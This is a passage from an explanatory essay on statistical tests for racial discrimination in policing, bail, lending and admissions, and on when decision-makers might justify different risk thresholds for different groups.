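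The threshold test has been less stable when used to compare stops in daylight and darkness. Officers find it harder to see a person's race after dark, so some researchers compare daylight and dark stops made at the same time of day. Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, ran the test separately on each group of stops in New York. It produced very different risk distributions for the same racial group, although there is little reason to think people carry weapons much more or less often just after sunset.

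Their alternative requires each group to have the same risk distribution by day and at night, and a threshold no higher at night than by day. The test again suggests that the police favoured white pedestrians. In simulations, it detected more of the biased precincts than the standard test did, but estimated the thresholds less accurately. The simulations met both requirements, so they don't show how well the test works when real policing doesn't meet them.

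Yuan and Ye argue that if every group's threshold falls at night, the thresholds must become more similar. But thresholds of 10% and 8% could fall to 9% and 4%, which would widen the gap from 2 percentage points to 5.

### Judges who differ in leniency

Many courts assign bail cases to judges by rota, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Researchers can then compare judges to study defendants close to the cut-off. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar white defendants. The stricter judge releases 60, of whom 12 are rearrested, and the more lenient judge releases 70, of whom 15 are rearrested. The 10 extra releases lead to 3 extra rearrests, so defendants at the margin have a rearrest risk of about 30%. If the same calculation gives 10% for black defendants, the judges are holding them to a stricter standard.

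*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) used this idea to study Miami and Philadelphia. White defendants at the margin were about 22 to 23 percentage points more likely than black defendants at the margin to be rearrested before their cases ended. A simple comparison of averages in the same data suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants. Two older tests that economists designed for police searches found no bias in either direction.

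Arnold and colleagues think the judges relied on inaccurate stereotypes. Black and white judges were both biased against black defendants, and inexperienced judges were more biased than experienced ones. If this is right, the judges may have meant to apply one threshold but overestimated the risk of releasing black defendants. They would still have broken the single-threshold rule, because their thresholds on true risk differed by race.

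*On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) showed that unequal risks at the margin don't prove racial bias as an earlier study had formally defined it. Suppose a judge releases parents with a risk of up to 40% and everyone else with a risk of up to 20%, regardless of race. If most of the white defendants near her cut-offs are parents and most of the black defendants near them are not, the white defendants at the margin will be riskier. This can happen even if parents are equally common in both groups, because the test compares only defendants close to a cut-off. The test can also miss real bias or suggest bias against the wrong group.

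Canay and colleagues say the comparison works only if a judge's threshold, which may vary with race, does not vary with anything researchers can't observe. Under this assumption, they add, more lenient judges should release riskier people at the margin. The estimates from Miami and Philadelphia did not appear to follow that pattern consistently.

In a 2020 correction, Arnold and colleagues changed their formal definition of bias to a difference in thresholds between white and black defendants at the margin. The judge who favours parents would count as biased under this definition, even though race does not influence her, and she also breaks the single-threshold rule. The study is therefore better evidence that the thresholds differed than of why they differed. Hull similarly argues in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* that such tests can show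 that a judge does not rank defendants by an accurate prediction of the relevant outcome.

A later study, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022), uses lenient judges to estimate something different, the average risk in each group. If a judge released everybody, that risk could be calculated directly from court records. No judge in New York City did, so the study extended the trend from the most lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who released everyone. It estimated the average risk of missing court or being rearrested at about 35% for white defendants and 44% for black defendants.

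The researchers could also use these averages to work out how many jailed defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if released. Suppose a judge sees 100 white defendants, 35 of whom would do so. If she releases 75 and 22 of them miss court or are rearrested, the other 13 must be among the 25 she detained. The researchers could therefore compare how often judges released black and white defendants who would have behaved in the same way.

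Across 595,186 cases, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than black defendants in the same courts at the same times. Among defendants who would have behaved the same way, the gap was 4.2 points, and about 87% of the judges released white defendants more often.

These results don't show that judges used different thresholds, because the comparison is a weighted average of gaps in error rates. The invented court releases 60% of A and 30% of B. The New York method would count 26 points of that 30-point gap as discrimination, although the court applies one threshold to everyone's true risk. Arnold and colleagues chose this measure to include the effects of accurate predictions as well as bias. With further assumptions about how judges decide, they also found evidence of racial bias at the margin.

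### Combining the simple tests

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) combines the benchmark and outcome tests and draws a conclusion only when they agree. If officers search black drivers more often than white drivers, and those searches find contraband less often, the combined test suggests that black drivers face a lower threshold. If only one of these is true, it is inconclusive.

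Gaebler and Goel prove that this works if the groups' risk distributions differ in the way Camp described. In that case, the likelihood ratio, which compares the groups' shares at each level of risk, never switches between rising and falling as risk increases. Under any common threshold, officers would then search at least as large a share of the riskier group as of the other group, with at least as high a hit rate.

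Suppose officers search black drivers more often than other drivers but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches (a lower hit rate). A common threshold can't explain the higher search rate if black drivers are the less risky group, or the lower hit rate if they are the riskier group. A higher threshold for black drivers would reduce their search rate and raise their hit rate, the opposite of the observed pattern, so their threshold must be lower.

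The invented court detains more people from B than from A, but detainees from B are also more likely to offend, so the combined test is rightly inconclusive. For A and C, which don't meet the condition, the test would wrongly suggest that C faced a lower threshold. With a threshold of 15% for everyone, the court detains all 100 people in C, of whom 21% would offend, and 40 people in A, of whom 37.5% would.

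Gaebler and Goel checked the condition with data on loan applicants, law students, criminal defendants and people stopped by the police. It held approximately in all four cases, and in simulations based on the data the combined test was almost always right when it was conclusive. But they had to estimate people's risks without knowing everything the decision-makers knew. The missing information could make one group's risks more spread out, and the test can fail when that happens.

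In records of 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022, the test suggested that 33 agencies discriminated against black people in deciding whom to search, and 32 against Hispanic people. It was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The outcome test alone suggested that about a third of the agencies had searched white people on weaker evidence than black people.

The proof behind Gaebler and Goel's test covers unadjusted selection rates and the outcome the decision-maker cares about. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, adjusts for reviewers' scores and judges papers by later measures of scholarly success. The researchers therefore describe their method as only inspired by the test.

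### Where the methods disagree

| Method | What it compares or estimates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark test | Selection rates | The groups have the same risks after any adjustments |
| Outcome test | Success rates | Average risk past the cut-off reflects the cut-off itself |
| Threshold test | Thresholds, from both rates in many places | Risks follow a particular curve, and races differ in the same way everywhere |
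| Comparison at the margin | Outcomes under stricter and more lenient judges | Judges differ in leniency but not in whom they would release first, and a judge's threshold varies only with race |
| Combined test | Selection and success rates | The likelihood ratio never changes direction |

In Raleigh, the benchmark and threshold tests suggest discrimination against black drivers, the outcome test suggests discrimination against white drivers instead, and the combined test is inconclusive. In North Carolina as a whole, all four tests suggest discrimination against black and Hispanic drivers. The statewide finding is therefore more secure than the Raleigh finding, which depends on the threshold test's model.

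Goel helped to develop both the threshold test and the combined test, but the two papers differ on how ordinary it is for the simple tests to agree and be wrong. Simoiu and colleagues thought their example of this, with red and blue drivers, "seems quite ordinary". Gaebler and Goel consider the assumption that rules it out "relatively mild", and now criticise the threshold test because its results depend on the exact form of the model. The combined test needs weaker assumptions, but it can't estimate how far apart the thresholds are.

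### Auditing an algorithm

An auditor can read an algorithm's cut-off directly, but it applies to a score, and she still has to find out what true risk that score represents in each group. Someone may have deliberately coarsened one group's scores, for example. She needs to inspect at least the following:

- **The whole file.** She needs the information that the tool ignores as well as what it uses. She can then make her own estimates of risk and count the people in each group whom the tool puts on the wrong side of the cut-off.
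- **The recorded outcome.** If the tool predicts arrests, she has to ask whether the police catch the same share of offenders in each group.
- **Results near the cut-off.** People just above it should have the outcome about equally often in every group. An average over everyone above it would bring back the problem with the outcome test.
- **The final decisions.** If judges release 40% of the white defendants and 20% of the black defendants whom a tool says to detain, a common cut-off in the software doesn't mean a common cut-off in court.
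- **The history of the tool.** Earlier versions and rejected cut-offs may show whether someone chose the current one because of its effect on a group.

Suppose a bank refuses applicants with a risk score of 15% or more. An auditor takes 1,000 refused applicants from each of two groups and estimates their risks again, using income records that the bank's scoring tool ignored. She finds that 300 people in the first group and 50 in the second have an estimated risk below 15%. If the bank had those records when it decided, it refused many more people from the first group than from the second who should have been accepted under its own threshold.

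Her estimates are still subject to the selective labels problem. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull address the same problem for bail in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. They show that an auditor can measure discrimination with four figures, two for each racial group: the average qualification for release, and how closely qualification and the algorithm's recommendations vary together. These figures are hard to estimate when some defendants stay in jail.

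## When is there reason for different thresholds?

A common threshold gives the best results if the stakes are the same for everyone, the decision-maker cares only about averages, there is room for everyone past the threshold, and no decision changes the value of another. Each of these assumptions fails in some real decisions. The remedy is sometimes to move the common threshold and sometimes to set different thresholds for different people.

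### When detention costs some people more

The invented court puts the harm of a detention at 1 and the benefit of preventing a crime at 4, so its threshold is 1/4. Suppose a defendant is the sole carer of two small children, who will go into foster care if the court jails her. If that doubles the harm, her threshold rises to 2/4, or 50%. With a risk of 30%, she should go free, because jailing her would do 2 units of harm for an expected benefit of 1.2. The court should jail a childless defendant with the same risk.

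In the 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel write that when costs and benefits vary, the best rule is to act on exactly those people for whom the expected benefit is positive. They also imagine a policymaker who sets a higher threshold for single parents because jailing them does more harm to society. A court that does this no longer applies a single threshold to true risk, though one could say it still has a single standard, that a detention must do more good than harm.

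Long points out that the threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If jailing members of some group did twice the usual harm, but the crimes they would otherwise commit did too, their threshold would stay at 25%. So evidence that detention is unusually harmful to a group isn't enough to justify a higher threshold for that group.

### Group averages and individual facts

Suppose 60% of female defendants are sole carers, but only 10% of male defendants are. The average harm of a detention is then 1.6 for women and 1.1 for men, which gives thresholds of 40% and 27.5%. Under these thresholds, a childless woman with a 30% risk goes free, while a father with the same risk who is raising his children alone is detained. By the court's own values, both decisions are wrong. If the court asked each defendant whether they were a sole carer, it would decide both cases correctly and would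 not need to consider the defendant's sex.

Different average stakes are therefore a poor reason for group thresholds when the court can find out each person's stakes. If it can't, the group average may be the best estimate it has, but then a childless woman benefits because other women have children.

Long thinks there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for black defendants and black communities, and that this might justify different thresholds. He credits Huq's *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019) with related points about the social harm of detaining black defendants. Long stresses that this argument depends on how much harm mistakes do, not on differences in base rates or false positive rates. It would support a higher threshold for black defendants even if the two groups had the same base rate.

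Some of those harms fall on the defendant, who may lose a job or a flat, and a court can ask about both. Others fall on a whole community and don't appear in any defendant's file. Long suggests that the harm of each mistaken detention may grow with the number of harmless people already in jail, since the residents of a street can cope better with losing one wage-earner than twenty.

Suppose the harm of every detention grows in this way in the invented groups, with the first detention from each group doing 0.5 units of harm and each later one doing 0.03 more than the one before. Jailing someone with a 30% risk has an expected benefit of 1.2, so it is worthwhile only up to a group's 24th detention. In A, the court jails the 10 people with a 60% risk and 14 of the 30 people with a 30% risk. In B, it jails the 30 people with a 60% risk and stops, because the next detention would do 1.4 units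 of harm. People with a 30% risk now have nearly an even chance of jail in A and none in B, although the court counts harm in the same way for both groups.

This is the strongest case for group thresholds, since courts could not replace them by questioning each defendant. But the relevant group is probably a neighbourhood, not a race. A race-specific threshold would help a black defendant from a street with no residents in jail, and would do nothing for a white defendant from a street that has lost many residents to jail. Crime may also do more harm where it is already common, which would be a reason to lower the threshold again.

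### When the court is unsure of its estimates

Dislike of risk doesn't by itself justify different thresholds for different groups. A judge who dreads releasing a killer can put a higher value on preventing crime, which lowers the threshold for everyone.

A court may have reason to use different thresholds if it knows less about one group. Suppose the 30% estimate is well established for A, but for the 40 people in B with that estimate, the true figure is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. Jailing all 40 would prevent either 8 offences or 16. A risk-neutral court uses the average of 12 and jails them. A court that mainly fears crime would act as if the figure were 40%, which amounts to a lower threshold for B. A court that mainly fears needless detention would act as if it were 20% and release them all. Both of these cautious courts treat people in B differently because too little is known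 about them, and better data would remove the reason to do so.

Long also mentions *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If a court gives harm to poor defendants one and a half times the usual weight, their threshold rises from 25% to 37.5%. But if the people they would attack are just as poor, the court must give the same extra weight to the benefit of preventing those crimes, and the threshold returns to 25%.

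### When there aren't enough places

If cells are limited but the stakes are equal, a court can keep a common cut-off, such as the 60% that fills the invented court's 40 cells. It could double the value it puts on preventing crime and still jail the same 40 people.

Singh and colleagues' method raises a common cut-off in this way. When they tested it with room for a quarter of the people, it identified between 41% and 70% of those who had the outcome. The method is reliable only if the results get steadily worse as the cut-off rises above the preferred level, which may not happen when the aim includes keeping the gap between groups small.

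Singh and colleagues conclude that fairness goals must give way to capacity. That is sound advice for someone working with a fixed number of cells, but a legislature that decides the number of cells also sets the threshold.

Local limits on jail space can produce unequal thresholds that nobody chose. Suppose A and B live in different counties, with 40 cells in A's county and 30 in B's. Each court jails the riskiest people it sees, so A's court jails people with a 30% risk and B's court releases them. Each court has one threshold for everyone it sees, but equally risky people in the two counties get different decisions. Sharing the cells would let both courts use the same threshold.

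Scarcity also makes it more important to ask what giving someone a place would achieve. Corbett-Davies and Goel use data modelled on the records of about 48,600 patients at an American hospital. They suppose that a programme of extra care has places for only 2% of these patients, and first predict which patients will be in the top tenth for medical spending.

| Rule for filling about 1,000 places | High-cost patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled |
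|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk | 758 | 205 |
| Equal false negative rates | 747 | 113 |

Equalising the false negative rates reduces both numbers. Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the ordinary rule missed a smaller share of the high-cost patients among them, and equalising the rates requires a higher threshold for black patients. Among women aged 25 to 34 the pattern was reversed, and equalising the rates would have enrolled more black patients than the ordinary rule.

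Corbett-Davies and Goel then estimate how much the programme would reduce each patient's chance of having complex medical needs. The estimated reduction was almost unrelated to how many chronic illnesses the patient already had (correlation 0.05). They used a simple model, so the exact figure may not hold up, but the distinction between risk and benefit is important. Suppose the programme would cut one patient's risk of serious illness from 80% to 78% and another's from 40% to 25%. A hospital that selects patients by a threshold on risk would accept the first before the second, even though the second would benefit more (15 percentage points rather than 2). If members of one group tend to gain more from the programme, a hospital that wants to do the most good will accept some of them ahead of equally sick people from another group.

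### When one decision affects the value of another

A college may think that students learn more in a varied class, so the value of admitting one applicant depends on who else is coming. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, represent this preference by adding a bonus, λ, to the value of each applicant from an underrepresented group:

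value = chance of graduating + λ (if the applicant is from the underrepresented group)

If λ is 10 percentage points, an applicant from that group with a 60% chance of graduating has the same value as an applicant outside it with a 70% chance. A single cut-off on value therefore sets a cut-off on the chance of graduating that is 10 points lower for that group.

A hypothetical college has 100 places and 200 applicants. In the underrepresented group, 20 applicants have a 70% chance of graduating and 40 have a 50% chance. Among the others, 80 have an 80% chance and 60 have a 60% chance.

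| Policy | Admitted from the underrepresented group | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, at 70% | 20 | 78 |
| Two cut-offs, small bonus | 30 | 75 |
| Two cut-offs, larger bonus | 40 | 72 |
| Lottery among all applicants | 30 | 67 |

Under either policy with two cut-offs, the college chooses by lot among applicants with the same chance of graduating when it can't admit them all. Each extra student from the underrepresented group lowers the expected number of graduates by 0.3. Statistics can't determine whether the variety is worth that reduction.

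A constant bonus is a simplification. If the purpose is for students to meet people unlike themselves, the first few students from a group should add more than the hundredth, so the bonus should shrink as their number grows.

### Keeping the prediction and moving the cut-off

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in a short economics paper also called *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a preference for fairness may change how a college uses a prediction but should not change the prediction itself. In their view, a college that wants a more varied class could, for example, set a different threshold for each group.

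However many students a college wants from a group, it should admit those most likely to do well. Suppose it has one more place for the underrepresented group and must choose between two candidates whose chances of graduating are 75% and 60%. A score that ignores race might rank them in the wrong order, perhaps because high marks from a poorly funded school indicate a better chance of graduating than the score reflects. With a score that includes race, the college admits the candidate more likely to graduate, and the class is just as diverse. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues found with college admissions data that including race could increase both equity and efficiency.

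Adjusting scores can have the same effect as adjusting cut-offs, as Long notes, but only while the people who use the scores don't know about the adjustment. A judge who learns that someone has taken ten points off one group's scores can add them back. Separate cut-offs at least let people see that the groups are being treated differently.

The argument is persuasive for a college that cares about who gets in and how well they do. It doesn't rebut the view that a college should never consider race. American colleges are also no longer allowed to use race in this way.

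### Judging policies by their consequences

In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel defended accurate risk estimates and similar treatment for similarly risky people. In the 2023 version of their paper, they recommend judging policies by their consequences. They still favour a common threshold where people agree about the stakes and there is no shortage, as in diabetes screening. Where people disagree, as in admissions, they want decision-makers to set out the trade-offs and choose among them openly. This is partly a change of emphasis, since the 2018 version already included the single-parent example.

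Their main new argument uses *Pareto dominance*. One policy dominates another if some people prefer it and nobody prefers the other. Suppose the members of an admissions committee all want more graduates and a more varied class, but disagree about how much variety is worth. They should all reject the lottery in the table, because the policy with the larger bonus gives 10 more students from the underrepresented group and 5 more graduates. They can reasonably disagree about the other three policies.

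Corbett-Davies and Goel prove that every undominated policy has a cut-off within each group, though the cut-offs may differ. Replacing a weaker applicant with a stronger one from the same group gives the college more graduates and leaves the mix of groups unchanged. They also prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, some well-known fairness criteria lead to dominated policies. One is a version of equalized odds, which requires groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate, and also among those who would not. With two groups, the college chooses two cut-offs. The number of places and the first requirement normally determine both, so the second requirement would hold only by coincidence.

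Another such criterion is *counterfactual fairness*, under which an applicant's chance of admission must be what it would have been if her race had been different, including any effect of race on her schooling and test scores. If the applicant with the highest chance of admission could have had any test score had she been of another race, her chance must equal an average of the chances of applicants of that race. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it has the maximum. The same reasoning then applies to everybody else, so all applicants must have the same chance and the college has to hold a lottery. A simulation with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them produced this result. The result depends on race affecting different applicants' test scores differently. If race lowered every score in a group by exactly 50 points, a college could satisfy the criterion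 with two cut-offs 50 points apart.

The theorem does not cover statistical parity or equal false positive rates. Each adds only one requirement to the limit on places, so two cut-offs can sometimes satisfy both the requirement and the limit. In the table, the policy with the small bonus admits exactly half of each group, and no other policy dominates it. Corbett-Davies and Goel object to such policies because they see no particular reason to stop at that point rather than at 25 or 40 students.

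Whether one algorithm dominates another also depends on which preferences count. Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in *Algorithm Design*, include people who care about the gap between groups' error rates as well as the errors themselves. Suppose a hospital's algorithm is right for 90% of Blue patients and 50% of Red patients, and the available data allow nothing better for Red patients. The hospital can narrow the gap only by misdiagnosing more Blue patients. Liang and colleagues show that if an algorithm can use group membership, the worse-served group's errors never need to rise, because any worthwhile narrowing of the gap comes from raising the better-served group's errors. Without group membership, narrowing the gap can sometimes require making both groups' errors worse. Philosophers call this kind of equality *levelling down*. It seems hard to defend in a hospital, where the extra mistakes help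 no one.

### What lower standards do over time

A policy's later effects can differ from its immediate ones, especially if people respond to the standard they face. In 1993 the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury modelled employers who want trained workers but can measure training only with an imperfect test. Workers decide whether to train before they apply, and two groups can start out with the same abilities and training costs.

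The groups can still end up unequal. In an example with invented numbers, trained workers pass the test 40% of the time and get an unclear result the other 60%. Untrained workers fail 80% of the time and get an unclear result the other 20%. Employers hire anyone with at least a 60% chance of being trained.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who train | 70% | 20% |
| Chance that an unclear result comes from a trained worker | 87.5% | 43% |
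| Whom employers hire | Pass or unclear | Pass only |
| How much training raises the chance of a job | 80 points | 40 points |

In the second group, few people train because training pays less, and it pays less because employers know that few people train. Employers apply the same 60% threshold to everyone's true probability and make no mistake about either group. The single-threshold rule can therefore preserve an inequality that has no basis in ability or the cost of training.

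Coate and Loury then asked what happens if the law makes employers hire from both groups at the same rate, which is 76% in the example. Employers might start to hire people in the second group whose test results are unclear. If workers in that group expect this, 70% of them train, the groups become equal, and the law is no longer needed.

But the policy can also backfire. If employers still expect few people in the second group to be trained, and that group is a small minority, the cheapest way to comply is to hire many of its members who fail the test. Training then raises a worker's chance of a job by only about 28 percentage points. If 15% of people train for that reward, employers meet the requirement by hiring everyone who passes or has an unclear result, plus 44 of every 68 who fail. Fewer people train than before, so employers are still right that the group is less qualified, and the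 law has to stay in place permanently.

In a 2018 paper on the labour market, Lily Hu and Yiling Chen describe a way to make a temporary intervention work. Employers must hire at equal rates from each group into a first, temporary job market, but in the permanent market that follows they can hire whoever has performed best. Good performance improves the reputation of a worker's group, which gives later members more reason to invest in skills. Under some market conditions, the groups converge and the equal-rate rule can end. Unlike in Coate and Loury's bad case, the better job still depends on performance, so the lower entry standard doesn't remove the reason to train.

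Loans can have delayed effects even if nobody changes their behaviour. Also in 2018, Lydia Liu and colleagues modelled a bank's effect on its applicants' credit scores, with a gain of 75 points for repaying a loan and a loss of 150 for defaulting. The expected change for a borrower with a chance p of repaying is

75p − 150(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, it makes money only on borrowers with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Someone with a 70% chance would gain 7.5 points on average from a loan that the bank expects to lose money on. Someone with a 55% chance would lose about 26 points. A somewhat lower cut-off for a disadvantaged group can therefore raise its average score, and a much lower one can reduce it. In simulations with American credit scores and this four-to-one ratio, equal lending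 rates lowered the average score of black applicants. With a ratio of ten to one, the bank was stricter with everyone, and equal rates did not have that effect.

The loans between two thirds and 80% also illustrate Kasy's (2024) complaint in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the interests of decision-makers, such as profit, rather than those of disadvantaged groups. A bank that applies an 80% threshold to everyone treats equally risky people alike, but it refuses loans that would on average improve the borrowers' credit. That is a reason to lower the threshold for all applicants. Lowering it for only one group needs a further reason, such as a limited budget for unprofitable loans or a special concern for that group's position.

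These three models show how a lower standard could help or harm the people it is meant for. They don't show which is more common, because that depends on quantities such as how many people would train for a given reward.

### Standards that people could reasonably reject

Judging thresholds only by their consequences can lead to standards that seem plainly unfair. Suppose jailing a surgeon does 3 units of harm, because her patients lose their operations, while jailing an unemployed man with no family does 0.5. Their thresholds are 75% and 12.5%, so the court releases the surgeon at a risk of 60% and jails the man at a risk of 15%.

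Long raises this problem when he asks whether a court may be more willing to jail irritating people because others will miss them less. He lists three possible answers but doesn't choose between them. A court might count only the effects on defendants, count the effects on everyone, or count effects on other people only if they belong to the defendant's own group. If the court counted only the effects on defendants, it would disregard the surgeon's patients, but it could still set a lower threshold for the unemployed man because he has no job to lose.

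The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of morality suggests a different reply. He holds that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and he compares individuals' objections instead of adding up benefits. The unemployed man can object that, because his life is less useful to other people, the court jails him at a risk at which it releases others. A common threshold would avoid this serious complaint. If the surgeon were jailed, the patients would have to wait or find another surgeon, which gives each of them a weaker objection.

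The case of the sole carer is different. A childless defendant can also complain that an equally risky carer went free, but he would find the principle behind that decision harder to reject. The carer's children have a strong objection of their own to losing their only parent, and the court would give the childless defendant the same protection if he had children who depended on him. Even here the answer isn't obvious, because the people who live near the carer could object to the extra danger.

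Someone who judges by consequences can respond that unequal standards cause resentment and reduce trust in courts, and that these are consequences too. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that fair procedures might be worth having for this reason. But this response makes the man's objection depend on whether enough people find out how the court treated him, when his complaint is about the treatment itself. Corbett-Davies and Goel also suggest surveying the public on how to balance competing goals. A survey could help a legislature decide how much a prevented crime is worth, but it could not settle whether the unemployed man has a fair complaint, because most respondents would not be in his position.
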